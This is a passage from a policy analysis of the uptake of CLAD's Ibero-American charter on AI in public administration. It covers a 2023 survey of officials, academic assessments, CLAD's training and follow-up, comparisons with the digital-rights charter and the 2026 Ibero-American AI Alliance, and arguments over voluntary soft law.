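The match is still weak evidence, because "extremo" is a common label in risk scales and the Colombian study includes Ecuador's bill among those based on the EU model.

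## What surveys, studies and CLAD's own follow-up show

The main survey connected with the charter took place before CLAD approved it, so it cannot measure uptake. CLAD has since offered officials training, exchanges and publications on AI, but it is unconfirmed whether it checks what members do with the charter. A separate Ibero-American charter on digital rights, also voluntary, has had working groups from 22 countries and a series of studies and standards. This suggests that voluntary charters in the region can get more follow-up than the AI charter is known to have had.

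### Conditions before the charter

Criado and CLAD staff sent a 15-question survey to the heads of administrative modernisation in Latin American governments. It ran from 8 May to 10 June 2023. They promised anonymity, and all 15 officials they approached replied. Criado doesn't say which governments the officials worked for. He describes the survey as covering the whole of Latin America, but CLAD had 23 member countries that November, 20 of them outside Europe.

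The officials had a low opinion of their own governments' readiness. They rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 (none) to 7 (total):

| Statement about the national administration | Mean score |
|---|---|
| It has the leadership needed to develop AI | 3.60 |
| Its technological infrastructure is adequate | 2.73 |
| It gives enough importance to adopting AI | 2.67 |
| Its staff have adequate AI skills | 2.40 |
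| It has legislation on AI in the administration | 2.13 |
| Its budget for adopting AI is adequate | 2.07 |
| It has implemented AI well and is at the forefront | 2.07 |

Criado writes that no average was above 3, but the average for leadership was. He also sees broad consensus in the answers, but the standard deviation was above 1.5 for most statements. That is a wide spread on a seven-point scale, so some governments were probably much better prepared than others.

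When asked what was holding AI back, 11 of the 15 chose regulation, 10 the digital divide, 9 the budget, 8 the governance framework and 8 the administrative culture. Choosing regulation could mean there were too many rules or too few. The low score for legislation suggests too few, in which case a model text like the charter would have met a need.

Only two officials named control by suppliers as an obstacle, but CLAD still put supplier neutrality and independence from private corporations into the charter. The experts who helped write the text probably had more influence on this point than the officials.

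The officials expected AI to help most with digitalisation (6.67 out of 7), productivity (6.47) and efficiency (6.40), and less with equity (4.80) and citizen participation (4.53). Their main worry was dehumanisation (4.80), followed by ethical problems and opaque algorithms (both 4.40). They mostly disagreed that government AI would reinforce prejudice against minorities (2.53). The charter places far more weight on non-discrimination and the right to challenge decisions than these officials did, so CLAD was asking for safeguards that many of its readers did not consider urgent.

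Criado acknowledges that the survey covers few cases, uses only descriptive statistics and may be biased because it relies on questionnaires. He is also not an outside evaluator, because he ran the survey with CLAD, published it in CLAD's journal and calls the charter an essential mechanism for building common ground in the region. His figures would be most useful as a baseline. Repeating the survey in the same offices today would show whether budgets, skills and rules had improved, though not whether the charter was the reason. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has done this.

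### Academic assessments

A second academic paper, *How to employ artificial intelligence in public administration?* (Rastrollo Suárez and Ferraro, 2024), appeared in December 2024. It sets governments three tasks: to resolve the legal and ethical dilemmas raised by how AI works, to explore its use in public decisions, and to protect citizens' rights against new threats. It discusses how Latin American governments have developed and received AI, with particular attention to the charter.

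How governments receive AI is a different question from how they receive the charter. The article also came out only 13 months after the vote in Varadero, when there was little implementation to observe. Rastrollo Suárez and Ferraro use CLAD's English title, so English-language research on the charter may appear under "civil service" as well as "public administration".

It is unclear whether any later study has tested the charter's effect. One would be hard to design because most Latin American countries belong to CLAD and the vote was unanimous, which leaves few countries for comparison. Researchers could instead compare agencies whose staff took CLAD courses with similar agencies whose staff did not, or interview the people who drafted national rules. Criado calls for more research on why governments choose their AI priorities and how they carry them out.

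### CLAD's own follow-up

CLAD's interest in AI predates the charter by several years. According to the charter's preamble, the final declaration of CLAD's 2019 congress in Buenos Aires was the first to mention the opportunities of AI in the region's public sector.

CLAD's work since Varadero has been mostly educational. It offers the charter in three languages on its website. It also reports there that its school and GIGAPP, a research network on government and public policy, completed a first course on generative AI tools for public officials in 2024. The course title mentions only the use of tools, not the social and ethical knowledge that the charter also calls for. It is unconfirmed how many officials attended or whether they studied the charter.

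Officials have also met to compare experience. A CLAD report on an exchange of good practices in Lisbon lists sessions on the risks and limits of AI in public administration, good data practice, and the court of auditors' use of AI. An auditor who has seen another country's system in use may well learn more from it than from a list of principles. But the effects of such visits are rarely visible in national rules, so any influence would be hard to document.

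In 2025 CLAD and SELA, the Latin American and Caribbean Economic System, published Maximiliano Campos Ríos's *Inteligência artificial e políticas públicas na América Latina e no Caribe*. Its subtitle describes the book as experiences and contributions for thinking about a regional roadmap. CLAD had already presented the charter as a roadmap in 2023, so its decision to co-publish the book suggests that it did not think the charter had settled what a roadmap should contain.

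CLAD also has a strategic plan for 2024–2026, almost exactly the charter's first three years. It is unconfirmed whether the plan sets targets for applying the charter, or whether CLAD collects information from its members about their use of it. Without such information, CLAD itself could not say which governments had acted on the charter.

The charter also competes for attention with CLAD's other charters. CLAD's *Presentación Carta Iberoamericana Gobierno Electrónico* lists six from 2008 to 2023, on quality, citizen participation, open government, ethics, innovation and AI. At that rate, a ministry receives a new set of voluntary commitments every two or three years. A single text can easily be overlooked, as the AI charter was in the Colombian procurement study that cited the innovation charter.

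Brazil has had the closest recent ties to CLAD of the four main cases. CLAD held its 2024 congress in Brasília, and its council elected Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister of management, as president. Brazilian officials could easily have learned of the charter through these ties, but the ties are not evidence that they used it.

### Mentions in other countries

The one confirmed mention of the charter outside the four main cases is in teaching material. Jorge Umaña's (2025) talk for a University of Costa Rica programme was mainly about the charter and presented it as a "call to action" for the country. A talk like this can introduce the charter to officials and students, but it doesn't oblige a ministry to act or show that the Costa Rican government responded.

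Umaña's slides also show how details change as a text circulates. They link to a first draft from August 2023 instead of the approved text, though comparing the two could show what CLAD changed in the three months before approval. The slides also describe the charter as backed by the UN General Assembly, which is unconfirmed. Umaña may have been thinking of the assembly's own AI resolution of March 2024.

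Argentina's public administration institute issued a note on the charter in 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the note does more than describe the charter's contents, or whether any government outside the four main cases names the charter in a strategy, decree or guideline. Such references are most likely in countries that wrote their first AI policy after 2023, because their officials had no earlier national text to build on.

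### Follow-up to other regional agreements

The charter on digital rights is the best comparison because it is close to the AI charter in date, region and legal status. Heads of state and government adopted it in March 2023, eight months before the AI charter was adopted in Varadero. SEGIB's *Horizonte digital iberoamericano* (2023) reports that by that October, working groups with representatives of all 22 Ibero-American countries were putting it into practice.

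Three years later, a progress leaflet by SEGIB (2026) listed those groups' studies on digital identification and interoperability and on models of digital governance, along with their guidelines on data protection and consumer protection. CLAD was the partner for the identification and interoperability work. The non-binding standards that ministers validated in Madrid in November 2026 appear to come from the same effort. CLAD can therefore take part in sustained follow-up when another body coordinates it and governments assign people to the work.

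Political rank may explain the difference. Presidents and prime ministers adopted the digital-rights charter, while only CLAD's council approved the AI charter. The next summit, in Cuenca in 2024, offered no chance to change that. Ruiz Devesa (2026) recalls in *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano* that few leaders attended and that the 22 countries failed to agree on a final declaration.

The ministerial summits on AI ethics, which began in Santiago in 2023, have had the advantage of being held regularly. The third, in Santo Domingo in June 2026, came with a roadmap for 2026–2027. Colombia hosted a separate ministerial summit in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, attended by representatives of 17 countries and territories, including all four main cases. Their *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) covers governance, AI ecosystems and education, and stresses the importance of the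 process that began in Santiago. Colombia's draft national policy is dated two days before the Cartagena summit opened, so Colombian officials were working on both at the same time.

Groups outside government also follow the ethics summits. Civil-society organisations and universities used the Santo Domingo summit to prepare a joint position, *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), for the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that July. Such groups can remind ministers of earlier promises, which is a modest substitute for formal reporting. It is unconfirmed whether outside groups follow the charter in a similar way.

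The newest agreement is the Ibero-American AI Alliance, which twenty countries launched on 3 November 2026 with voluntary contributions of up to 500,000 euros a year, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). Argentina and Paraguay did not join. Two days later, the Madrid summit backed the Alliance in its final declaration, again without those two governments, according to Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026).

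Members of the Alliance plan to cooperate on a shared data space in which each country decides what to release, on language models for Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, and on access to computing power. Europa Press reports that each participating country must make a public contribution, in money or in kind, under a common governance model. The charter has no comparable arrangement.

The two texts overlap less than their names suggest. The Alliance's three lines of work concern the resources for building AI, while the charter's concrete measures mostly concern how agencies should control the systems they use. In 2024, Criado recommended that the region reduce its dependence on closed foreign technology and consider an intergovernmental body for AI governance. The Alliance partly meets both recommendations, but many governments had their own reasons for wanting digital sovereignty.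 It is unconfirmed whether the Alliance's text cites the charter.

| Agreement | Who backed it | Follow-up | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI charter, 2023 | CLAD's council | Publications and a course on AI tools; monitoring unconfirmed | None in the text |
| Digital-rights charter, 2023 | Heads of state and government | Working groups from 22 countries, studies and standards | Unconfirmed |
| AI ethics summits, from 2023 | Ministers and senior officials | Third summit in 2026, with a 2026–2027 roadmap | Unconfirmed |
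| AI Alliance, 2026 | 20 countries at launch | Common governance model planned | Voluntary contributions |

The Alliance is too new to count as a success. Ruiz Devesa says the cooperation system that came out of the Madrid summit has stricter monitoring and evaluation, but warns that many of its measures have yet to be carried out.

### Arguments about soft law

Latin American countries are acquiring a shared vocabulary for AI, but much of it comes from sources other than CLAD. Uruguay's transparency recommendations and Colombia's directive both use the OECD's definition of AI, and CLAD's own terms do not appear in the strategies examined. So far, then, there is little evidence for one possible argument for a voluntary charter, that it helps officials in different countries compare systems and share rules by giving them a common vocabulary.

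The argument that the charter influences policy through training is stronger, because CLAD does teach officials and bring them together. Officials could also apply their training years later without citing a source. The argument is therefore hard to confirm or refute, at least until CLAD publishes attendance figures or follows up with former students.

Supporters can also point to governments that lack the staff to write AI rules from scratch. Low scores for skills and budgets in Criado's survey show that this need existed. Uruguay, Chile, Colombia and Brazil are poor tests of this argument because all four had AI policies before the charter. A small country or a town council would be a better test, and the charter explicitly mentions the smallest administrations.

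An office with few staff needs instructions more than principles, and other organisations now supply such instructions. The Inter-American Development Bank addresses its policy model to decision-makers who want to know what they can do "desde hoy" (from today). *Guía de implementación de proyectos de inteligencia artificial en el sector público* (Clavijo, 2026), written for the UN's economic commission for the region under a cooperation programme with Germany, explains how to run AI projects. CLAD's 2026 course book may offer similar help, but it came out more than two years after the charter.

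A voluntary text may also have been the most that CLAD's members would accept. Argentina and Paraguay declined to join even the Alliance, which is voluntary and lets each country decide which data to share. The unanimous vote in Varadero came three weeks before Javier Milei took office as Argentina's president, and his government might not have supported the charter. A binding version would have faced more resistance, so the alternative to a voluntary charter was probably no regional text.

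Critics can answer that a charter without reporting is easy to forget. The digital-rights charter partly supports them, since regular working groups coincided with visible results, but those groups did not require a binding treaty. CLAD could ask its members for a short annual account of their registers, audits and training without reopening the charter. Even a partial response would give it more information than it is known to have now.

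The charter's lack of funding matters less than it may seem. Nine of the 15 officials in Criado's survey named the budget as an obstacle, and a charter without funds does not solve that problem. But Colombia approved a costed AI policy without relying on regional money, and the Alliance's contributions are small compared with a national budget. If the ceiling of 500,000 euros applies to each country, all twenty together would raise at most 10 million euros a year.

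The objection that best fits the evidence is that the charter competes with other texts. Governments already prefer to cite the UNESCO and OECD recommendations. Officials can now also turn to development-bank guides and to SEGIB's *Modelo de gobernanza digital en Iberoamérica* (2026), which, like the charter, covers state capacity, data governance and algorithmic audits. An official who wants a source for an audit rule has several to choose from, some of them newer or more detailed than the charter.

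Overlapping texts can still advance a policy. A minister who reads the same call for audits in documents from CLAD, SEGIB and UNESCO may take it more seriously than if it came from only one of them. The charter would then have contributed to the result, but nobody could separate its influence from that of the other documents unless the drafters kept records.
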